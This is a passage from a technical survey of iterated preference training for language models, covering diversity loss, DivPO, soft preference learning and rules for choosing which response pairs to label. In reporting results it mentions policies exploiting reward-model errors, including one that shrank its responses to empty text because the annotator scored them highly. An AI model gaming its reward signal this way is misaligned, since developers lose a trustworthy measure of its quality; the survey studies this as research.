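Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, repeated a cycle of sampling answers, checking them and training on them. They tried three training methods: supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and the two in turn. To measure diversity, they sampled 50 answers per problem from Mistral-7B after each round. Distinct n-grams, embedding distance and, for maths, the share of distinct equations all fell over the rounds, among both correct and incorrect answers. DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than supervised fine-tuning did.

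Accuracy rose at the same time, in the best case from 61.8% to 72.8% on GSM8K, and levelled off after four or five rounds. But given enough attempts, the first model could already solve nearly all the problems that later models had apparently learned to solve. Wu, Li and Liu conclude that the rounds mostly taught the model to choose better among answers it could already produce. If so, further rounds will not easily restore an answer that the model has stopped producing.

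Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, saw the same decline over six rounds of DPO. They reset the reference model to the previous policy each round, which in theory makes the loss of diversity accumulate. Variety among correct answers fell most on easy questions, by 43.8% on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale compared with 19.7% on the hardest. The two studies share an author, a base model and two of their datasets, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

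*R-Diverse* (2026) also tracks diversity within and across rounds, but its model writes practice questions rather than responses for people to compare. It describes a related problem in which questions look different but exercise the same skill.

### Larger candidate sets and data from earlier rounds

In Qin and colleagues' experiment, increasing the number of samples per question from 10 to 50 on its own left the plain method with less variety. A possible explanation is that with more samples, more questions had both a correct and an incorrect answer, which gave more pairs to train on.

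Their remedy has two parts. The first is to pool the responses from all earlier rounds with those of the current one. The second is to choose a varied subset from the pool:

1. Sort the responses into correct and incorrect ones.
2. Discard extreme outliers, which tend to be poor answers.
3. Pick one response at random.
4. Add whichever remaining response makes the chosen set most diverse, and repeat until there are five.

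The table shows the results on GSM8K with 50 samples per question, for the best of the six rounds. The diversity figures are for correct answers.

| Method | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounds | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| With earlier rounds | 0.348 | 0.118 | 71.6% | 97.4% |
| With varied selection | 0.440 | 0.145 | 71.6% | 97.6% |
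| With both | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |

The two parts together raised diversity by up to 45% without lowering accuracy, and most of the gain came from selection. The extra variety didn't help the model solve more problems, though. On the harder MATH dataset, the model solved 60.6% of problems at least once in 50 attempts with plain rounds and 58.6% with both parts. The new solutions were different ways of reaching answers the model could already find.

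Pooling also saves computation. Qin and colleagues compared it with drawing enough new samples in each round to match the pool's size without reusing old responses. Over six rounds, pooling took 60 samples per question, compared with 210 for the alternative, and still produced more variety. Responses from early rounds contain approaches that the later policy has nearly stopped using. Meta had seen the same problem with Llama 2, whose rhyming recovered after the company brought back older samples.

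This method is easier to use in maths than with human preferences for two reasons. First, a correct answer stays correct, whereas Meta's reward models for its chat characters lost much of their accuracy on new comparisons within about a month. Second, a program can check 50 answers to every question with very little computation before the selection starts. With human preferences, a reward model would have to separate the good answers from the bad, and its mistakes would affect which answers are selected.

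### Choosing which responses win

When a reward model scores the candidate responses, developers commonly build each DPO pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. This gives the clearest contrast in quality, but it also repeatedly rewards the same kind of response and ignores others that score almost as well.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change the pairs. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

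1. Sample many responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put every response near the top of the range of scores in one group and every response near the bottom in another. A threshold $\rho$ sets how near. If scores run from 2 to 12 and $\rho$ is 30%, the groups are those above 9 and those below 5.
3. From the top group, take the rarest response as the winner. Rarity can mean a low probability under the model or the use of uncommon words.
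4. From the bottom group, take the most common response as the loser.

With $\rho$ at zero, this is best-against-worst pairing. In their first test, Lanchantin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. The starting model named more than 10% of them Astrid. They sampled 10,000 people from each model and divided the number of different names, cities or jobs by the number of correctly formatted outputs. The last column below multiplies this ratio by the number of correctly formatted outputs to recover the number of different answers.

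| Model | Diversity score | Correctly formatted | Different values per attribute, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.1% | 4,551 | 1,100 |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 9,925 | 2,000 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 9,999 | 850 |
| Offline DivPO, by word frequency | 45.0% | 9,873 | 4,400 |
| Online DivPO, by word frequency | 54.1% | 9,980 | 5,400 |

The score falls as the number of valid outputs grows, because repeats become more likely. Offline DPO more than doubled the valid outputs, so its lower score doesn't prove that it narrowed the model. Online DPO did reduce diversity, since it gave fewer different values in twice as many outputs. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback loop in online training, where the policy's narrower responses become the next training data. This is some of the clearest evidence that online training needs protection against narrowing,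 although the experiment used a single prompt and rewarded only the format.

In a second test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than those from best-against-worst DPO, and the reward model scored them 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen DPO lists contained 31 different words, and sixteen DivPO lists contained 58. The word "witness" appeared in eleven of the DPO lists. The advantage shrank when an untrained Llama model turned the lists into paragraphs, with the DivPO stories containing 15% more different words and scoring 2% lower. A reward model gave all these scores, so nobody knows whether people would find the DivPO stories as good.

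The method adds little computation if the developer is already scoring large candidate sets, such as the 100 responses per title used here. But its pairs don't record preferences. In the test with invented people, many pairs contained two equally valid outputs, one with a rare name and one with a common name, and the loss used the one with the rare name as the preferred response. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to score unusual outputs higher, so a developer should keep them out of its training data.

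Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, train agents, models that complete a task through a series of actions, without labeling one successful action as better than another. From the middle of a successful attempt, a larger model tries other actions and continues each one to the end of the task. Training favors successful actions over failed ones, as in DPO. For two successful actions, it aims for a ratio of probabilities equal to the square root of the reference model's, so 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1. On tests of navigation, rule puzzles and web shopping, this gave the highest success and the widest range of successful strategies among the training methods compared, including DPO and two adaptations of DivPO. However, a model with 122 billion parameters has to play out every alternative to train one with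 1.7 billion. With human annotators, the developer would also have to record ties, which a forced choice between two responses doesn't allow.

### Changing the objective

Soft preference learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, leaves the pairs alone and changes the loss. It gives the policy's entropy a weight $\alpha$ and the pull towards the reference model a separate weight $\beta$:

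$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary DPO. The new loss uses the same probabilities as DPO, so it adds almost no computation. Its optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to the DPO policy's probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. For example, if the DPO policy gives two answers probabilities of 95% and 5%, setting $\alpha = 2\beta$ changes them to 81% and 19%. Two samples then differ 30% of the time instead of 9.5%.

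The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature for whole responses. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature makes an odd word more likely at every step, and one odd word is enough to spoil a response. If each token has a 1% chance of going wrong, 87% of 200-token responses contain at least one error. Soft preference learning keeps DPO's ranking of complete responses, so a garbled response stays less likely than any good response that DPO ranked above it.

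Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three measures of quality against each of three measures of diversity. On all nine plots, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO sampled at higher temperatures, and on six it also beat sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens. Quality still declined as $\alpha$ grew, though the text stayed readable.

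The maths experiments used models trained on a different dataset. On the hardest GSM8K problems, soft preference learning beat DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. DPO did better on easy and medium problems. The hard problems were only part of a 200-problem sample, so the 10% gain may come from just a few problems.

These experiments trained each model once. Over several rounds, the formula predicts that soft preference learning keeps answers more diverse than DPO does, but weakens what the model learned in earlier rounds. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer one of two equally likely answers, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the developer resets the reference model each round. With DPO, the favoured answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 92% over three rounds. With soft preference learning and $\alpha = 1$, it rises to 60%, 65% and then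 67%, and never passes 69%, because each round also halves the answer's existing lead (in log-odds).

Each round also halves, on a log scale, the reference model's other preferences between responses, including its preference for coherent text over nonsense. If the starting model made a garbled response a million times less likely than a good one, that response would be only about six times less likely after three rounds. Developers would have to make up the difference with comparison data, and annotators rarely see enough garbled text for that. A developer who uses soft preference learning in rounds should therefore keep the original reference model throughout.

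## Experiments with simulated annotators on what to label

A varied set of candidate responses gives the developer many pairs to choose from, but each label covers only one pair. Researchers test which pairs are worth labelling by repeating the same training with different selection rules and comparing the resulting policies. A simulated annotator, usually a reward model trained on human choices, supplies the labels. In most of these experiments, the same model also scores the finished policy.

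Experiments use simulated annotators mainly because human labeling would take too long. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested eight rules that need labels, on about 60,000 prompts each. At one five-minute comparison per prompt, that would take people 40,000 hours, or about twenty working years for one person. A simulated annotator also applies the same standard to every rule, whereas human labels can become inconsistent when the group of annotators changes between batches, as Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. The drawback is that these experiments can't distinguish a rule that works only because the annotator is a model from one that would work with people.

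### Labelling where reward models disagree

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari and colleagues. Their policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The annotator is a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It scores two responses, converts the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and chooses at random according to that probability, so it sometimes picks the response it scored lower. They made the annotator larger than the policy so that its choices would be hard to imitate, as people's are.

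To choose between the 120 possible pairs of a prompt's sixteen responses, the algorithm uses a reward model with 100 small output networks, called heads, each of which predicts the annotator's choice. Each head adds together a random network that never changes and a network that learns from the labels. With plenty of relevant labels, the learning networks compensate for the random ones and the heads agree. Where labels are scarce, the random networks keep the heads apart. The algorithm sends the annotator the pair with the largest variance in predicted choice:

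$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'} \operatorname{Var}_z\big[p_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\big],$$

where $p_z$ is the prediction of head $z$. Suppose half the heads give the first response a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.16. If every head says 50%, the average is the same but the variance is zero, and the algorithm passes over the pair. It also passes over a pair if every head says 98%.

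Before the first label arrives, the heads are random, so their disagreement mostly reflects how differently the underlying language model represents the two responses. At that stage, the rule roughly amounts to picking dissimilar pairs. Asghari and colleagues used these untrained heads to produce their published examples. In one, the rule chose "positive" and "Neutral." over two wordings of the same answer. In another, about a 1933 order against hoarding gold, the lowest-variance pair is two almost identical sentences. The responses in the highest-variance pair reach the same conclusion but support it differently.

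### The nudge that prevents collapse

Online training has often improved a policy for a while and then ruined it, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". They prevent this with one extra term. When the policy trains on response $y$ compared with $y'$, the update changes the log-probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, the affirmative nudge. The policy trains on each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives the better response a 60% chance, the two signals without the nudge are +0.1 and −0.1. With $\epsilon$ at 0.02, an invented value, they become +0.12 and −0.08.

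Going back to a version of the policy from before the collapse or lowering the learning rate also works, but both gave worse results than the nudge. Asghari and colleagues do not explain why the nudge works, but their sampling method may be the reason. If the responses were ordinary samples from the policy, adding the same number to every signal would make no difference on average. But they sample each token from only the five most likely, so the nudge steadily moves probability to those five from all the other tokens, where most garbled text comes from. If this is the reason, the nudge may also make responses somewhat less varied, but they do not measure variety.

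### How much of the gain comes from selection

Asghari and colleagues found that the full algorithm, with fewer than 20,000 labels, matched offline training on 200,000. They measured performance by how often the annotator preferred each policy's responses to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. Earlier work on exploration had reported reducing the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

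The tenfold saving in labels is for frequent updating and selection combined, and Asghari and colleagues don't report the saving from each separately. The fairest test of selection compares two versions of the online algorithm, one that labels a random pair from each candidate set and one that labels the pair with the most variance. The version with selection had the higher win rate. It also has a larger reward head, but a larger head did not help the other algorithms. Even with random pairs, online training did much better than offline training.

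Online training also differs from offline training in more than the frequency of updates. The offline policy trains on one random pair per prompt. The online policy trains on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses, then trains in the same way on a second batch of prompts that the annotator never sees. That makes about four training pairs for every label, three of them chosen and scored by the reward model alone. The online algorithm also has the nudge. Some of the apparent benefit of fresh labels may therefore come from getting more training out of each label.

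The reward model seems to be essential. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from the labels, as DPO does, the result was only somewhat better than offline training. They developed all the algorithms by trial and error and say they do not give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also expect one million labels to match a billion labels collected offline. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels,

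$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method, and extended both curves. The number $b$ sets how quickly the win rate approaches 100%. If exploration has the values $a_1$ and $b_1$ and offline training has $a_2$ and $b_2$, offline training needs

$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_2\left(\frac{n}{a_1}\right)^{b_1/b_2}$$

labels to match $n$ labels with exploration. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that $b_1/b_2$ is about 2.2. Starting from the same tenfold saving, a ratio of 1.9 would give a saving of about 340 times at a million labels, and a ratio of 1.5 would give about 70 times.

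The offline experiment stopped at 200,000 labels, and the projection extends its curve to 5,000 times that number. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate with enough labels. If offline training levels off lower, no number of offline labels would match exploration, and the ratio would be meaningless. The measured tenfold saving is much better supported.

### A strong result for random pairs

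A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reported that selecting what to label made no consistent difference. They used online DPO to train four policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on requests that tested harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Each run used about 10,000 comparisons. The annotators ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver to three versions of GPT-5.

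Their selection rule has two stages:

1. Estimate how unpredictable the policy's responses to each prompt are, and keep the prompts with the highest values. The estimate, called entropy, is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the sampled responses.
2. Among those prompts, label the pairs with the largest margin, meaning the widest gap between the policy's implicit scores for the two responses.

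The first stage favours prompts with long answers, because every token adds to the total. A response of 200 tokens, each with a 90% chance, has a value of 21, while a response of ten tokens, each with only a 20% chance, has a value of 16.

Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and annotator, each with three runs. Selected pairs did better in the other 10. Random pairs did better in all six combinations where a version of GPT-5 supplied the labels. Oh and colleagues also tracked accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability, to catch policies that score well with the annotator but lose general ability. The table shows six of the 27 combinations, chosen to show the range, with changes in accuracy given in percentage points.

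| Task, policy and annotator | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Change in accuracy, random | Change in accuracy, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
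| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Gemma-2B, Skywork | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

In the third and fourth rows, selection seems to have prevented a collapse. In one Gemma run with the Beaver annotator, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, while the win rate rose above 70% because Beaver rated empty responses above the starting model's answers. A Llama policy trained with DeBERTa responded to a question about what naphthalene does by commenting on an election.

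Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may offer protection in fragile cases like these, but the evidence is mixed. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations when pairs were random and in three when they were selected. In one of those three, random pairs caused no loss. Results also vary so widely between runs that a single failed run out of three could account for most of these drops, so the difference between six and three may depend on a handful of runs.

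Selection was also slow. One cycle of sampling, choosing pairs and updating took 180.93 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds for random pairs. With a model as annotator, this adds a lot of time for no gain. The delay would matter less with human annotators, because 64 five-minute comparisons take more than five hours of their time.

### Why the two results do not conflict

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
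|---|---|---|
| Pairs selected | Most disagreement among 100 reward heads | Widest gap in the policy's own implicit scores, on high-entropy prompts |
| How the policy learns | From a reward model's scores | Directly from the labels, by DPO |
| Main comparison | Offline training with random pairs | Online training with random pairs |
| Policy size | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
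| Labels per run | Up to 200,000 | About 10,000 |

The tenfold saving is measured against offline training, whereas both competitors in the experiments of Oh and colleagues train online. Their result is therefore not evidence against frequent updates. It bears only on the further gain that Asghari and colleagues found from selection, where the two rules use nearly opposite criteria. The margin rule selects pairs with a wide gap in implicit scores, which means that the policy already strongly favours one response. The other rule selects pairs on which the reward heads disagree, because the labels so far do not establish which response is better. For example, a policy with any training would show a wide gap between "positive" and a garbled string, so the margin rule might choose that pair. The disagreement rule would exclude it if all the reward heads predicted that "positive" would win.

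Oh and colleagues tested only this rule and say that others might do better. No experiment has yet compared variance, margin and random selection in the set-up of Asghari and colleagues.

Feng and colleagues ran a smaller test of the margin rule as part of their work on PILAF. They had the policy write eight responses and labelled the ones with the highest and lowest implicit scores. In periodic training the final reward was −10.13, against −10.16 for two ordinary samples, and in online training it was −5.54 against −4.96 (higher is better). The policy stayed closer to the reference model, but choosing responses with a wide gap in scores again brought no useful gain in reward.

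### Near-ties or clear differences

Statistical theory gives a reason to prefer close pairs. In the derivation by Feng and colleagues, the information in one label about the model's parameters is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\, g\, g^{\top},$$

where $p$ is the true chance that the first response wins, and $g$ is the difference between the two responses in how their scores respond to a change in each parameter. The first factor is largest for an even contest. But an even contest is informative only if $g$ is also large, which rules out pairs such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

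*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also favours close contests and proposes choosing the pairs with the smallest differences in reward, because they are the most ambiguous. Yang and colleagues had tested such a rule two years earlier. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO and sampled eight responses to each prompt. A reward model called PairRM then labelled one pair per prompt, which was either the pair with the smallest gap in implicit score, the pair with the largest gap, or the first two responses. Choosing the smallest gaps produced the best policy and choosing the largest produced the worst, according to both PairRM and GPT-4, which had no part in the training.

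They also ranked pairs across the whole set of prompts. Adding 5,000 small-gap pairs to the 15,000 pairs with the largest gaps clearly improved the policy, while adding 5,000 large-gap pairs to the 15,000 with the smallest gaps made it worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that a policy overfits when it trains on pairs it is already confident about. That confidence was often misplaced, since even on the pairs with the largest gaps, the policy's ranking matched PairRM's only 61% to 63% of the time, compared with 54% to 55% on those with the smallest gaps.

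Two experiments that name the same method can label opposite pairs, so the direction of the rule is easy to get wrong when comparing studies. Oh and colleagues used a rule based on a 2024 method by William Muldrew and others. Yang and colleagues describe that method as favouring large gaps because it assumes an untrained model and very few labels, conditions in which large gaps change the model most. But *CoAct* (2026) attributes to Muldrew and others a rule that labels the pairs with the lowest certainty, and uses it as a baseline.

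Melikidze and colleagues then found strong evidence of clear differences between selection rules. They had 30 open models from 12 families respond to the same prompts. An ensemble of reward heads estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picked two responses to compare. The annotator was a language model that rated responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. They used each rule's labels to train one 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gain in points over the starting model, averaged over four tests for the DPO model and on one benchmark for the reward model. They treat differences below 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as noise.

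| Rule | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses that each look best under a random draw of the heads' estimates | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One that looks best and one that looks worst under such draws (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest gap under optimistic estimates (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |

With the last two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better DPO model than 60,000 chosen at random. InfoMax, the closest of these rules to that of Asghari and colleagues, did much worse than random choice for DPO. For the reward model, it did slightly better than random choice, but the difference was within the margin for noise.

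The gap here is a different quantity from the one in the results on small gaps, so the findings do not necessarily conflict. Yang and colleagues and Oh and colleagues measured the gap with the policy being trained, so a wide gap meant that the policy had already formed a preference. Melikidze and colleagues predicted the gap with separate reward heads. Their policy began DPO with every implicit score at zero, so a pair could show a clear difference in quality that the policy had yet to learn. Their pool of 30 models also contained many weak responses to serve as clear losers, whereas sixteen samples from one policy rarely differ that much.

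The two columns also suggest why Asghari and colleagues' rule succeeded. A label can help a reward model learn what people prefer, or it can serve as a direct training example for the policy. Uncertain pairs may be good for the first purpose and poor for the second. Asghari and colleagues use uncertain pairs to train the reward model, but much of the policy's training comes from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. DPO has to use the same pairs for both purposes. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by changing one part at a time.

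The size of the gains should also be treated with some caution, because most of the improvement with the two large-gap rules came from a test of truthfulness and from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the responses. Melikidze and colleagues also had to generate responses from all 30 models before choosing a pair, so their method needs fewer labels but more computing.

### PILAF in practice

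PILAF does without a large candidate set. It draws some pairs from two altered versions of the policy, one further from the reference model and one closer to it. The exact theoretical method requires sums over all possible responses, so Feng and colleagues use an approximation in their experiments. For half of the pairs they sample normally. For the other half, they adjust the policy's logits (the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities) at every step:

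$$h^{+} = (1+\beta)\,h_\theta - \beta\, h_{\text{ref}}, \qquad h^{-} = (1-\beta)\,h_\theta + \beta\, h_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the policy and the reference model. Each altered response needs both models, so a pair takes on average as much compute as three ordinary responses instead of two.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a Skywork reward model as annotator. In the first round the policy and the reference model are identical, so PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling. The comparison therefore starts in the second round, from a policy that all methods share. The last column is the KL-penalised objective, which is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

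| Sampling in the second round | Reward | Divergence from reference model | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Highest and lowest of eight by implicit score | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference model, with XPO's bonus | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about 40% sooner. Feng and colleagues count this as a 40% saving in labels, but a developer who collects labels periodically buys each batch before training on it, and would have to know in advance that a smaller batch was enough to save money.

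When responses were sampled and labelled at every training step, PILAF reached about the same reward as ordinary sampling (−4.88 against −4.96), but with less divergence from the reference model (15.4 against 21.5). Another experiment started both methods from a policy that had overfitted an old dataset. With ordinary sampling, the policy moved quickly away from the reference model while gaining less and less reward. PILAF was unsteady at first but ended with a higher reward and a much smaller divergence.

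### Choosing prompts and planning the first batch

Asghari and colleagues collect one label for every prompt and leave the choice of prompts to future work. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) selects prompts as well as responses. The policy generates twenty responses to a prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the response it scores highest. If the vote is unanimous, the annotator is not asked for a label, and the policy trains on a pair labelled by the ensemble. If the votes are widely split, the annotator compares two responses. The first is the response that a randomly chosen reward model scores highest, and the second is the response that the ensemble disagrees about most when comparing it with the first.

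A split vote can also mean that two good responses are nearly the same. To remove such cases, Singhal and colleagues compute each member's own uncertainty about the pair,

$$-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

and discard the pair if the average exceeds 0.6. If every member puts the chance at 50%, the average is 0.69 and the pair goes. If half say 90% and half say 10%, it is 0.33 and the pair stays. The ensemble's average forecast is 50% in both cases, so a rule based on that alone could not tell them apart.

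With up to 30,000 labels, AERO produced higher win rates than online DPO with random pairs for policies with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Its lead over SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble, was smaller but consistent. Singhal and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, but only once. AERO adds pairs labelled by its own ensemble, so its policy trains on more data for each annotator label. This makes it hard to say how much the choice of prompts contributed.

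The filter would be risky where people's values differ. If 65% of people prefer a secular answer and 35% a religious one, a well-trained ensemble will predict that split, and the filter will discard the pair as ambiguous, because it drops all pairs with a predicted preference between about 29% and 71%. The policy would then stop learning about many questions that divide people.

AERO and the online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues both update their rules after each small batch. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, consider a developer who has to send out a whole batch at once, which they say is common with human annotators. In the first round there are no implicit scores to rank. Han and colleagues generate many responses per prompt and choose the pairs for all prompts jointly, so that they can use the labels to estimate precisely the parameters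 that matter most for the final policy. They prove matching upper and lower bounds on the policy's shortfall, both of which depend on the chosen pairs through a single information matrix. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset, their designs needed fewer labels than common rules did.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses past data to set the size of an exploration bonus. Most earlier methods apply the same bonus to every task.

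### Dividing labels between rounds

A developer with a fixed budget must also decide how many labels to buy in each round. Yang and colleagues compared three schedules over three rounds, all using the smallest-gap rule. The scores are win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.

| Prompts per round | Win rate judged by PairRM | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
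| 10,000 each time | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

They recommend collecting more of the labels in early rounds, because a better early policy produces better responses for later ones. The results give little reason to prefer either the second or the third schedule over the other, since the two judges rank them differently. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so chance alone can move a win rate near 13% by about a point. The evidence against saving most of the labels for the end is slightly stronger, because both judges rank that schedule last.

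The rule for choosing pairs seemed to matter more than the schedule. The policy improved in all three rounds when the pairs with the smallest gaps were chosen, but with random pairs it improved for one or two rounds and then declined. Three rounds also gave a better policy than a single round that used all the prompts.

The experiment favours early labelling in one respect, because PairRM's preferences never change and a label from the first round is just as valid in the third. A developer whose reward models go out of date within about a month, as Meta's did, would need to keep some of the labelling budget for later.

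### What to do with old labels

After each round of labelling, the developer can train the next reward model on all the labels so far, on a sample of them, or only on the latest. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared these choices over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. (A policy is over-optimised when it exploits its reward model's errors.) They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model acted as the annotator, labelling responses to 1,000 prompts in each round.

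After one round, the annotator's average score fell below zero once the policy's divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, all three ways of combining the data kept the score positive even at that distance, provided each round restarted the policy from the original model. Training on all the labels worked best. Training on a sample from all rounds, equal in size to one round's data, was only slightly better than training on the latest round alone, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than the mixture of old and new. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

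Wolf and colleagues also tried reusing old reward models by averaging their scores or their parameters. With small reward models, neither method was better than using only the latest model. With larger ones, averaging scores worked nearly as well by the fourth round as training on all the labels. But averaging scores requires running several models throughout the policy's training, whereas reusing labels only makes the reward model's training longer.

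Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it became over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. They attribute this partly to falling entropy, which left too little variety in the policy's responses for it to recover. Moving the starting point only part of the way towards the latest policy gave steady improvement but didn't match full restarts. However, restarting wastes earlier training and limits how far the policy can go. The online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues never restarts, which may be why it depends so much on the nudge.

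These models are very small by current standards, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model was 0.0001, far weaker than usual. Both make over-optimisation easier to study, but they also make it hard to tell how many rounds a large policy would keep improving.

### What a simulated annotator leaves out

The simulated annotators in these experiments do not get tired. Rules that select uncertain or closely matched pairs give people the hardest comparisons one after another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they count every label as equally expensive, although some pairs are harder to judge. If hard comparisons take twice as long, a rule that needs 40% fewer labels takes 20% more working time. Tired people also make mistakes. If an annotator answers a close comparison wrongly 20% of the time, the label carries only $(1 - 2 \times 0.2)^2 = 36\%$ of the information it would otherwise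 have. Random selection would lose less information because it includes more easy pairs.

*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates users with some human faults. These users compare short stretches of behaviour rather than text. They judge mainly by how each stretch ends, choose partly at random, make mistakes, skip some questions and declare some ties. Reward models trained on their labels differed substantially from those trained on perfect labels. Of these faults, Asghari and colleagues include only random choice, in exactly the form that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

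The variance across a single reward model's heads also doesn't measure disagreement among people. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer because of their values and 40% prefer the other. As labels accumulate, every reward head learns to predict 60%. The variance falls to zero and the selection rule chooses other comparisons, although the developer still doesn't know who prefers which answer or why. In an experiment with one simulated annotator, this does no harm because there are no groups to discover.

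The experiments also leave out the delay in getting labels. Collecting fewer than 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means about 313 batches in sequence, or six years if a vendor delivered one a week. The developer would have to order far larger batches, and labels for many of the pairs chosen together might provide the same information. Asghari and colleagues tested selection only with small batches, so their results don't show how much of the saving would remain with larger ones.

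Finally, the simulated annotator applies the same standard throughout, so it is reasonable to keep every old label and to stop asking about a pair once the reward heads agree. People's standards can change between rounds, and the heads may then agree only because they all learned from the same outdated labels. Selecting pairs by disagreement would miss this change, so a developer would still need to collect labels on some random pairs in every round to detect it.

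## Studies of human annotators and of feedback from users

Unlike simulated annotators, people need time to read, they disagree with one another, and they may contradict their own choices a few days later. This affects how many labels a developer can afford and how useful each label is.

### How long a comparison takes and what it costs

In *DxHF* (2025), a study of an annotation interface, 160 people compared answers to everyday questions from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and 95% of the comparisons took less than 200 seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators had a harder task: they read a deliberately difficult question, a source document such as a news article or research paper, and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took them 419 seconds on average, excluding outliers such as breaks.

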